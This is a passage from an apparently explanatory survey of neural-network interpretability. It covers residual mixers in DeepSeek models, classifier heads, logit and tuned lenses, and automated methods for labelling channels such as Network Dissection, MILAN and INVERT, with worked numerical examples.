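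In layers 0 to 21, the label "skip" is wrong for any single stream. By the same rough estimate, less than 1% of a difference between streams would survive all 44 blocks. If a researcher patches stream 2 at layer 5 and looks for the effect at layer 20, whatever the path itself carries that far should be spread over all four streams. The label is still correct for the mean of the streams, apart from the small error left by 20 rounds of rescaling. DeepSeek's earlier 27-billion-parameter model mixed its streams more thoroughly. Li and colleagues note that after 30 or more blocks, every entry of its combined mixer was between about 0.17 and 0.35, where complete averaging would give 0.25.

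Nobody knows why the later mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash are so close to the identity. Mixing may not be useful there, or training may have had difficulty moving the mixers away from the identity. The second explanation is plausible because Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training is slow to move mixers that are near the identity. There is some evidence for the first from adding mHC to a model that was already trained. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) got a lower test loss with mixers fixed at the identity than with trained ones, for every number of streams they tried.

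Other companies have already simplified the design. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with identity mixers, so each stream has a true skip connection again. DeepSeek kept the mixers in its next model but changed the read map. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that each block now reads the streams with weights computed at the previous block, which saves a pass through memory. "The read map of block 12" could therefore mean the one block 12 computes or the one it uses, so a researcher who patches it has to say which.

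"Residual mixer" is the more accurate structural label for the path in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it suggests mixing in the later layers, where there is hardly any. Software that relies on structure can't distinguish the paths that mix from those that hardly do. The earlier rule for finding residual blocks in a graph requires a path without weights, so it would miss all 86 of the model's blocks, including the 42 whose paths work almost like plain skips.

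## The classifier head: how much of the classifying it does

Every path through or around a network's blocks ends at the classifier head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the head as the part that "defines the task", because the same transformer body can do quite different jobs with different heads. In many image networks, the body, meaning everything before the head, does nearly all of the classifying. "Classifier head" is an accurate structural label, but it can give the impression that the head does the classifying and the body only prepares the input.

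### A weighted sum and a softmax

The head multiplies the body's final features, f, by a table of weights, W, and usually adds a bias for each class. This gives one score per class, s = Wf + b. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose a network has two classes, beagle and teapot, and no biases. The features for one photograph are (2, 1), and W is the identity table, which copies its input, so the scores are also 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the probability of "beagle" is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73, and that of "teapot" is about 0.27. In this example, the body has already computed the scores, and the head only converts them into probabilities.

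The same classifier can divide the work differently. For any invertible table A,

Wf = (WA⁻¹)(Af)

so an engineer can add A to the end of the body, cancel it in the head, and leave every output unchanged. Let A replace the two features with their sum and their difference. The features (2, 1) become (3, 1), and the new head computes (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for "beagle" and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for "teapot". The probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27, and the two networks agree on every other photograph too. But the first network has a feature that is the beagle score, while in the second the head has to work it out. No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

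The body can do all of the classifying in this way, but the head can't. If beagles produce the features (0, 0) or (1, 1) and teapots produce (0, 1) or (1, 0), the head can't separate the two classes, because no weighted sum of the features does.

### Heads that never train

If the body can absorb A, it should be able to learn to work with almost any head. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, tested this by fixing the head's weights before training. Each class had a weight vector of length 1, at right angles to every other class's vector. They also scaled each input's feature vector to length 1. The only trainable parts of the head were the biases and one overall scale factor.

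The scale factor has a large effect on the predicted probabilities. With 1,000 classes, features that point exactly at the right class give it a score of 1 and the other 999 classes a score of 0. Softmax then gives the right class a probability of e / (e + 999), or 0.27%. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 96%.

| Network | Photographs | Trained head | Fixed head | Head's share of the weights |
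|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.01% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.56% |

Keeping the head fixed during training lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, even in ShuffleNet, a small network for phones, where the head holds more than half of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the network with the trained head fitted its training photographs considerably better but did no better on new ones.

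Hoffer and colleagues concluded that trained heads are largely redundant. This is fair for new image classifiers, since the networks in their study could adapt to the fixed head weights throughout training. An existing network still depends on the head it was trained with, so putting a random head on a finished ResNet-50 would ruin its predictions.

### Retraining only the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did the opposite experiment. They froze a trained body, threw away its head and trained a new one. One of their tasks was Waterbirds, which requires the network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by detecting water.

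Here is a simplified version with two features. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for water in the background and −1 for land. Suppose the original head computes

waterbird score = 1 × bird + 2 × background

With a weight of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If retraining changes the weights to 2 and 0.5, the same bird scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and is classified correctly, although the features haven't changed. The real network behaves similarly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

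They trained the new heads on a small set of examples in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the answer. "Worst group" below is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the network classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, old head → new | Average, old head → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
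| Hair colour in portraits (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences conflict (MultiNLI) | Words like "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue was usually reliable. The new heads also benefited from better-balanced examples, but balance would not have helped if the frozen features had contained no information about the bird. In one version of the experiment, the background matched the bird in every training picture. The resulting network scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

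However, the Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, which probably gave it good bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this earlier training, using pictures that placed an easy image above a harder one. A new head could usually recover the harder image's class from the features, except when the easy image predicted the answer perfectly and the harder one was a photograph of a car or truck.

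They also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. When the two conflicted, the original ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. A new head trained on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the entire network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%, so the head alone achieved about a fifth of the change. The new head also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

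I see no conflict between the two sets of experiments once the order of training is clear.

 

A network's body can adapt to almost any head during training, but once the body is frozen, the head's weights determine which features affect the classification. Retraining the head can therefore make a label less accurate without changing the channel it describes. After the retraining, "responds to water" is as true of a background channel as before, but "raises the waterbird score" is much less true.

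### Heads in language models

Fixed heads did worse on text. Hoffer and colleagues trained a small language model with a fixed head and a fixed input table, and random weights gave poor results. Weights from word2vec, a tool that gives similar words similar lists of numbers, did better, but perplexity was 81.2, compared with 74.1 for the fully trained model. Because they fixed both the head and the input table, it's unclear how much of the gap came from the head.

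The large number of classes probably isn't the whole explanation, since fixed heads also worked in image networks with 1,000 classes and only 512 or 256 features. Hoffer and colleagues suspected that the relations between words matter. If a sentence could continue with "big" or "large", the model has to give both a high score, which is easier if their weights are similar.

More recent experiments tend to freeze other parts and keep the head trainable. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) freezes the input table but keeps a full trainable head. In *Growing Transformers* (2025), the model gains blocks in stages, and each stage trains only the newest blocks and the head.

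In some models the head isn't a separate part. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use one table both to turn tokens into numbers and to score them, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B use two. In a model with a shared table, nnterp's `embed_tokens` and `lm_head` are two names for the same weights, so editing the head also edits the input embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that training shapes the shared table mainly for its use as the head.

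In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters each, with the same six-layer transformer body but different heads. The largest head used all 4,096 of the body's features, while the others first reduced them to a smaller number, as low as 32. The model with the largest head needed a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss of the model with the smallest.

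A narrow head limits which predictions a model can express, but even two features are enough to make any token the most likely one. If the tokens' weights are points around a circle and the features are an arrow from the centre, the token the arrow points at gets the highest score, and lengthening the arrow brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. (Two features can't favour tokens on opposite sides of the circle at the same time.) Godey and Artzi therefore attribute the slow training to the gradient. They measured the training signal passed back through the head in several model families and found that 95% to 99% of its size never reached the body.

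Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objected that a narrower head changes the model's scores as well as the signal to the body. To separate these effects, Murugan trained small models with ordinary heads and halved only the number of directions in the signal returning to the body. The loss rose by 0.06, compared with 0.18 when the head was half as wide. The part of the signal that doesn't reach the body still trains the head. Blocking that part of the head's update in an even smaller model raised the loss by 0.63, more than any other change Murugan made to that model. This suggests that a language model's head has a good deal to learn, although Murugan's models were almost a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's.

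### The logit lens

The residual stream has the same length at every layer of a transformer, so researchers can apply the head before the last layer, as Csordás and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B. This technique, the logit lens, dates from 2020 ("logit" is another word for a score before softmax). If h is the stream after some layer,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where "norm" is the usual rescaling before the head. It amounts to ablating all the later blocks at once and seeing what the model would predict.

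In GPT-2, the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. But the answer may form before the first layer at which it ranks first, as a tiny model can show. Suppose the stream in the middle of a network is (1, 2), and a later block adds (1, −1) to make (2, 1). The head gives the first token a probability of 0.27 in the middle and 0.73 at the end. The block may have changed the prediction. But if the block always swaps the two numbers, the answer was already there in a different order, and the lens misread it. This is the same problem as with the table A, but inside the body.

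Real models change how they store information from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked poorly on several models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often just the current token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others, and its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

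A bias of this kind can be mistaken for a finding. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which covers language models that receive pictures through an added part, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45 on pictures that contained cats and no dogs.

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, multiplies the stream by a table and adds a list of numbers before applying the head. Each layer has its own table and list, which are trained to bring the lens's output close to the model's final predictions while the head stays fixed. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a lens of this type raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. The paper also traces how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". This process first shows up at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, and six layers earlier with the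 tuned lens. The layer where an answer appears to form therefore depends partly on the lens.

The tuned lens can also show a result before the model has computed it, because it is trained to predict the final answer and may infer that answer from clues in the stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a Jacobian lens to address this. For each layer, the method measures how a tiny change in the stream would alter the final stream, both at the current token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table J, and the lens applies the head to Jh instead of h. In the two-number example, J is the swap itself, so the lens recovers (2, 1). The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

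A lens that covers only the next token can miss concepts the model will use later. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", even though "basketball" would be an odd next word there. The Jacobian lens includes later tokens, but it only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

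None of these lenses shows by itself that the model uses the information the lens finds. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never rank first. Belrose and colleagues ablated the directions in the stream that most affected their tuned lens, and these tended to have a large effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the tuned lens and the model use similar features. To support a claim about a particular answer at a particular layer, a researcher would still have to patch that layer.

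### A head that assigns channels to classes

Designers can prevent much of this ambiguity by building the network to keep its features in class order. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) did this for an image classifier, the Feature-Align CNN, by changing its head and skip connections.

The head has no weights. It divides the last layer's channels into equal groups, one per class, and each class's score is the average activation of its group. With 600 channels and 100 classes, the first six channels produce the score for the first class, the next six the score for the second, and so on. The head then divides each score by the total instead of applying softmax. An arbitrary A can no longer move between body and head, because the head has no weights to cancel it.

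The new skip connection, which they call "dampened", is

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_{L−1} + (1/L) tanh(F(X_{L−1})))

where X_L is the output of layer L and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Layer 2 gives its input and its new output equal weight, while layer 24 gives the new output a weight of only 1/24. At layer 1 the input's weight is zero, so nothing skips the first layer.

Farvardin and Chapman proved two theorems about the design. The first is that the average of the maps in a class's group is the class's Grad-CAM heatmap, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM is a popular method for drawing a heatmap of the regions that raise a class's score. It weights each channel by how strongly the score responds to it, then adds them up. With the averaging head, every channel in the class's group has the same weight and all the others have zero, so the sum is proportional to the group's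 average. The theorem applies only to the last layer. It follows from the head alone, so it would also hold in an untrained network.

For the second theorem, multiply the equation above by L/24 in a 24-layer network and write S_L for (L/24)X_L:

S_L = ReLU(S_{L−1} + tanh(F(X_{L−1}))/24)

This is an ordinary residual block followed by ReLU, except that F can't add or subtract more than 1/24. The rescaled maps therefore change by at most 1/24 per layer. (Where the network shrinks its maps, the theorem compares them at the same size.)

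Farvardin and Chapman take this to mean that features keep their alignment through the network. But small steps can add up to a complete change. After layer 8, no rescaled value can exceed 8/24, and eight more layers can bring it back to zero. Something similar happens in their own example, a photograph of a stork, where the early maps for "stork" are partly active over the grass and the activity there fades after layer 9.

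| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Align CNN | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Same, with a trained head | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| Same, with a trained head and plain skips | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.89% | 78.10% | 83.44% |

The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy compared with the same network without it. On the two harder datasets, the head without weights was even more accurate than the trained one, which fits Hoffer and colleagues' results. The full design scored 1 to 2 points below the best ResNet, but that ResNet had a better training procedure, and Farvardin and Chapman don't report how their design performs with that procedure.

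They also tested the heatmaps by removing the pixels marked as most important and measuring the drop in accuracy. Slower methods that repeatedly cover parts of the picture did better when few pixels were removed. This may be partly because the new network's maps can't be negative, so they can't mark regions that count against a class.

A channel in the "stork" group of the last layer has a role label by design, because it feeds only the stork score. Training still determines whether it responds to storks or to the grass around them, so researchers need separate tests to give it a concept label.

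## Concept labels for channels in image networks: Network Dissection and its successors

In most image networks, nobody assigns channels to classes in advance, and large networks have too many channels for people to name by hand. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming by comparing each channel's activation map with regions that people had marked in photographs.

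### Scoring the overlap

Network Dissection needs a large collection of labelled images. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

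For each channel, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the marked picture, and treat the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), where M is the set of active pixels and L the set of pixels marked with the concept:

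   IoU = (total pixels in both M and L) / (total pixels in M or L or both)

5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector for it if the score is above 0.04.

The totals in step 4 run over all pictures that have at least one label of the same category, such as "object" or "colour".

Suppose a channel has 400 active pixels, 600 pixels show dogs, and 200 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25. That is a high score for this method, even though half of the active pixels lie outside the dogs. Bau and colleagues' project page shows ResNet channels labelled "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane", with scores from 0.09 to 0.29.

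At the cut-off, the match can be much looser. With the same 400 active pixels and 600 dog pixels, an overlap of 39 is enough (39/961 = 0.041), so a "dog detector" could have 90% of its active pixels outside the dog. A channel can also fall below the cut-off when all its active pixels show the concept. If 20,000 pixels show sky and all 400 active pixels lie within that area, the IoU is 400/20,000 = 0.02, and the channel doesn't get the label "sky". Because step 2 fixes the share of active pixels in advance, the score favours concepts that cover a similar area.

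*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) recommends reporting other measures alongside IoU. In the dog example, the label covers 50% of the active pixels (200/400), and the channel is active on 33% of the dog pixels (200/600). The paper also finds that changing the threshold changes the labels, and that a lower threshold favours some categories of concept. "Dog detector" therefore means that, of the concepts on the list, dogs best match the top 0.5% of the channel's activations.

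### Detectors in ResNets and older networks

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each label described most of a channel's top 15 image patches. In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the workers accepted 37% of the labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the last. For the same channels, they accepted 82% and 91%, respectively, of descriptions written by other people. These figures exclude channels for which people had found no valid description, including 62 of the 256 in the last layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, breaks the results down by category. In the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the object labels and 39% of the texture labels.

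ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper networks seem more interpretable. But ResNet has many more channels in that layer than VGG or AlexNet, which gives it more chances to match a concept. VGG had the most concepts per channel. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 channels also produced many more detectors, although widening it further added few.

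Training also affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising many objects. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, probably because it never received a coloured input.

To test whether single channels are worth naming at all, Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. As with the table A in the discussion of classifier heads, the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs don't have to change. The rotated channels matched 80% fewer concepts than the originals, whereas they should have matched about as many if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction. Zhou and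 colleagues also retrained the layers above, which reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated channels and 51.9% with the originals. The original channels therefore line up unusually well with human concepts, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment.

A channel's label describes it under one set of weights and can change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places, 139 of the 256 channels kept their concepts. Channel 15 changed from white dogs to waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" as labels in between. For most of the channels that changed, the new concept looked somewhat like the old one, usually in shape or texture.

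### Free descriptions: MILAN

A channel that responds to something outside Broden's list of concepts gets either no label or the nearest match on the list. Conversely, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their method, MILAN, starts from the 15 pictures that activate a channel most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. The researchers had three people describe such sets for each of about 20,000 channels and neurons in seven networks. They used the answers to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d to the set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person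 would use d for any channel. MILAN then picks the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Without the factor 0.2, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions. Hernandez and colleagues reduced the weight of the second term because at full weight it penalises common words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

The second term favours specific descriptions. One channel in the MILAN paper is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Suppose people would describe its regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass around animals" with probability 0.06, and that across all channels the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". MILAN gives "animals" a score of −1.70 and "grass around animals" −1.43, so it chooses the more specific phrase.

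MILAN's evaluation used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, to compare its descriptions with human ones for networks it hadn't trained on. For ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, ordinary captioning 0.27 and Network Dissection 0.25. For the same architecture trained on images of places, MILAN scored 0.31 and captioning 0.30. *DeViL* (2023) later reported averages of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for a standard captioning model trained on the same descriptions and 0.382 for its own method. Mutual information is a sensible way to get specific labels, but these scores don't show that it is necessary.

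They also do not show that the labels are right, because the human describers saw the same 15 pictures, and a set full of collared dogs would mislead both them and MILAN. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and say that the real test is whether the labels are useful. MILAN also makes plain errors on unfamiliar material, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's use on other kinds of task is limited because it depends on a special set of human descriptions.

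### Ranking pictures: INVERT

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which avoids the laborious marking of regions pixel by pixel and requires only a record of which pictures contain a concept. It averages a channel's map into one number per picture and then computes the AUC, the share of pairs in which a picture with the concept gets a higher number than a picture without it. If three dog pictures get 5, 4 and 1 and two other pictures get 2 and 0, the dog picture has the higher number in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for a random label.

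INVERT can also combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one ResNet18 channel, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96. A broader label, covering public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, had an AUC of 0.82. Bykov and colleagues found this trade-off in all four networks they examined, with the narrowest labels usually scoring highest.

A channel can have a high AUC for a rare concept even if its strongest activations come mostly from pictures without that concept. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with 50 in each class. At an AUC of 0.99, the average picture from a class still ranks below 1% of the other 49,950, or about 500 pictures. INVERT also includes a significance test, but applies it after selecting the best of 1,473 concepts. Dozens of unrelated concepts would pass at the usual 5% level by chance, so a significant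 result is weak evidence unless researchers correct for the number of concepts searched.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In ResNet18, INVERT named 73.2% of them correctly and Network Dissection named 19.2%. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it needs a map to compare, and a classifier's output is a single number. On two models that label every pixel, INVERT scored 98.8% and 95.2%, and Network Dissection scored 95.1% and 95.2%.

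INVERT first labelled channel 154 in ResNet18's average pooling layer "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks rely on Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the collection. The network had not changed, but INVERT now labelled the channel "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

They then traced how channel 154 affects a class score. The averaged channels feed directly into ResNet18's head, so each one's contribution is its activation times its weight. The three channels with the largest weights for "carton" included channel 154 and a channel labelled "box". For a photograph of a carton with a watermark, a heatmap of channel 154's contribution covered the watermark, and a heatmap of the "box" channel's contribution covered the box. The weight table shows channel 154's connection to the class directly,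 so "raises the carton score" is a well-supported role label for it. In earlier layers, a channel's output passes through other layers before it reaches the head, so a researcher would need to intervene on the channel to support such a label.

Similar labels often have AUCs too close to choose between. In *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and revise labels, three methods label channel 1388 of ResNet-50 "chameleon", "lizard" and "viper", with AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98.

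### Channels and attention heads in CLIP-ResNet

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions, turns both into lists of numbers in a shared space, so researchers can compare part of an image's list directly with the lists for words. Some versions use a ResNet with an attention layer in place of the final average pooling. The heads of this layer collect information from different places in the picture.

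Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split this output by channel and head. The contribution of channel n through head h is

r(n,h) = (a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) × w(n,h)

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the channel's activations at each place, the a's are the weights the head gives those places, and w(n,h) is a fixed list of numbers. If a head gives two places weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the channel's activations there are 10 and 0, the contribution is 7 × w(n,h). Adding up all the pairs gives the image's list. The split works only for the last layer, because earlier blocks apply ReLU after each addition.

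Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with its best approximation along one direction, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. This follows from the formula, in which only the number in brackets varies from picture to picture, though they present it as a finding. The more informative result is that accuracy fell to 66.9% when they allowed each whole channel only one direction. A channel can therefore mean somewhat different things depending on the head that reads it.

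Bu and Gandelsman then described each direction with a weighted set of common English words. Channel 624 responds to butterflies, and its main words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". The pictures to which it contributes most through head 21 show clothing with butterflies on it, but the strongest word for that channel-head pair is "butterfly", and none of its words refers to clothing. They noticed the narrower meaning by looking at the pictures. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things.

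To test how much the pairs mattered, they replaced the least active 80% with their averages, which lowered accuracy by only about 5%. They also used the labels to outline objects in pictures without further training. This gave an average IoU of 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method they tested on the same model. That score required 20,000 pairs per class, and using 100 gave only 20.0%. The information about a class seems to be spread over far more pairs than anyone would want to name individually.

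### Contrastive examples

All of these methods can confuse a concept with things that usually appear beside it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding pictures that look similar but leave the channel mostly inactive. For each top picture, it uses CLIP to find the most similar picture whose activation is below the channel's average.

They use the pairs twice. First, they show both sets to a model that describes images and ask what appears only in the active set. In a test on 200 features, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the active pictures. Second, they subtract what the two pictures have in common. If p and q are CLIP's lists for the active picture and its partner, both scaled to length 1, the result is

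v = p − γ(p · q)q

where γ sets the strength of the subtraction. Averaging over the pairs, with more weight for stronger activations, gives a list of numbers for the channel, and the method chooses the label whose own list matches it best.

In a simplified example, a feature responds to spider webs, and two numbers represent each picture, the first for "web" and the second for "spider". A picture that activates the feature shows a spider in its web, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Its partner shows a spider without a web, so q = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" scores 0.6. After the subtraction with γ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), so "web" scores higher. Bouanani and colleagues found a real case like this, in which earlier methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". One of the pictures that most strongly activate that feature shows a web with no spider.

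The subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the similar pictures showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, so the method chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

### How faithful the labels are in 2026

A label is faithful, in the sense these researchers use, if it matches what makes the channel active. Bouanani and colleagues measured this in three ways:

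- **Activation on generated pictures.** An image generator draws pictures of the label. The score is the channel's average activation on them, divided by its highest activation on real pictures.
- **AUC.** This is the same measure as INVERT's, but it compares the generated pictures with 500 random photographs.
- **Correlation.** A second image-text model, SigLIP, scores how well the label fits each of a set of real photographs. The researchers correlate these scores with the channel's activations.

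They compared their method with three earlier ones on 200 strongly active units from each of four models. Two were ResNets and two were sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features that are mostly inactive. All the methods below could choose from the labels the contrastive prompts had produced.

| Method | Activation on generated pictures (ResNet-50) | AUC (four models) | Correlation (four models) |
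|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, γ = 1 | 41.2% | 0.90 | 0.257 |
| Contrastive, γ = 0.5 | 38.7% | 0.89 | 0.258 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.9% | 0.88 | 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 35.2% | 0.88 | 0.283 |
| SemanticLens | 34.1% | 0.85 | 0.248 |

The contrastive method scores best on the first two measures and Linear Explanations on the third. Bouanani and colleagues say this is because Linear Explanations uses the channel's whole range of activations instead of just the highest ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the same problem for explanations in general. It breaks each measure down into what the measure compares, how it assesses each comparison and how it combines the results.

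*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared measures by testing them on neurons whose correct labels are known. Correlation was best at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones, at 0.88 out of a possible 1, ahead of IoU, the measure Network Dissection uses. The last column of the table therefore deserves the most weight, and its scores are low. A correlation of 0.28 means that a label accounts for about 8% of the variation in a channel's activations. SigLIP's mistakes lower the correlation, so the labels may be somewhat better than it suggests, but one short label still leaves out most of what a typical channel does.

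The 41.2% is harder to judge because it compares an average with a single maximum, so even a perfect label would probably fall well short of 100%. The contrastive method reached 62% on one of the sparse autoencoders, which suggests that that autoencoder's features are easier to name than ResNet channels.

The results were less consistent on photographs of skin lesions. The active pictures and their partners were so alike that subtracting at full strength removed useful information, and the correlation was 0.216, below CLIP-Dissect's 0.229. Subtracting at half strength raised it to 0.253. That test covered only 64 features, and the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 are about as large as the differences.

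Labels can also change with the pictures used to find them, as the chameleon label did. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by repeating the labelling on random resamples of the pictures and reporting a set of concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. Resampling the original pictures would not have helped with channel 154, however, because "Chinese text" wasn't among the candidate concepts.

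### Selectivity and importance

None of these three measures involves changing the network, so even a perfect score would support only a response label. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often stop at this kind of evidence. People tend to assume that a channel must be important if it is selective, meaning that it responds much more to some things than to others.

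Much of the evidence on whether selective units matter comes from ablation, which means deleting units and measuring the effect. A 2018 study led by Morcos found that units selective for one class were no more important to image classifiers than unselective ones, and possibly less. Another team got the same result when it deleted one unit at a time, but selective units mattered slightly more when it deleted many together, probably because other units can compensate for a single missing one. Results in language models were mixed. Deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting others, but removing the "sentiment neuron" from one network barely affected how well it detected sentiment.

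Ablation can't show whether a new network would need selective units, so Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks were less selective but performed about as well, and some performed better. This is strong evidence that good performance doesn't require selective units but, as with the fixed classifier heads, weaker evidence about whether a trained network that has such units relies on them.

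They propose a stricter test for finished networks. If curve detectors matter, deleting them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and deleting the more selective ones should reduce it more. They also propose deleting a "curve" direction spread across many channels to see whether accuracy falls further.

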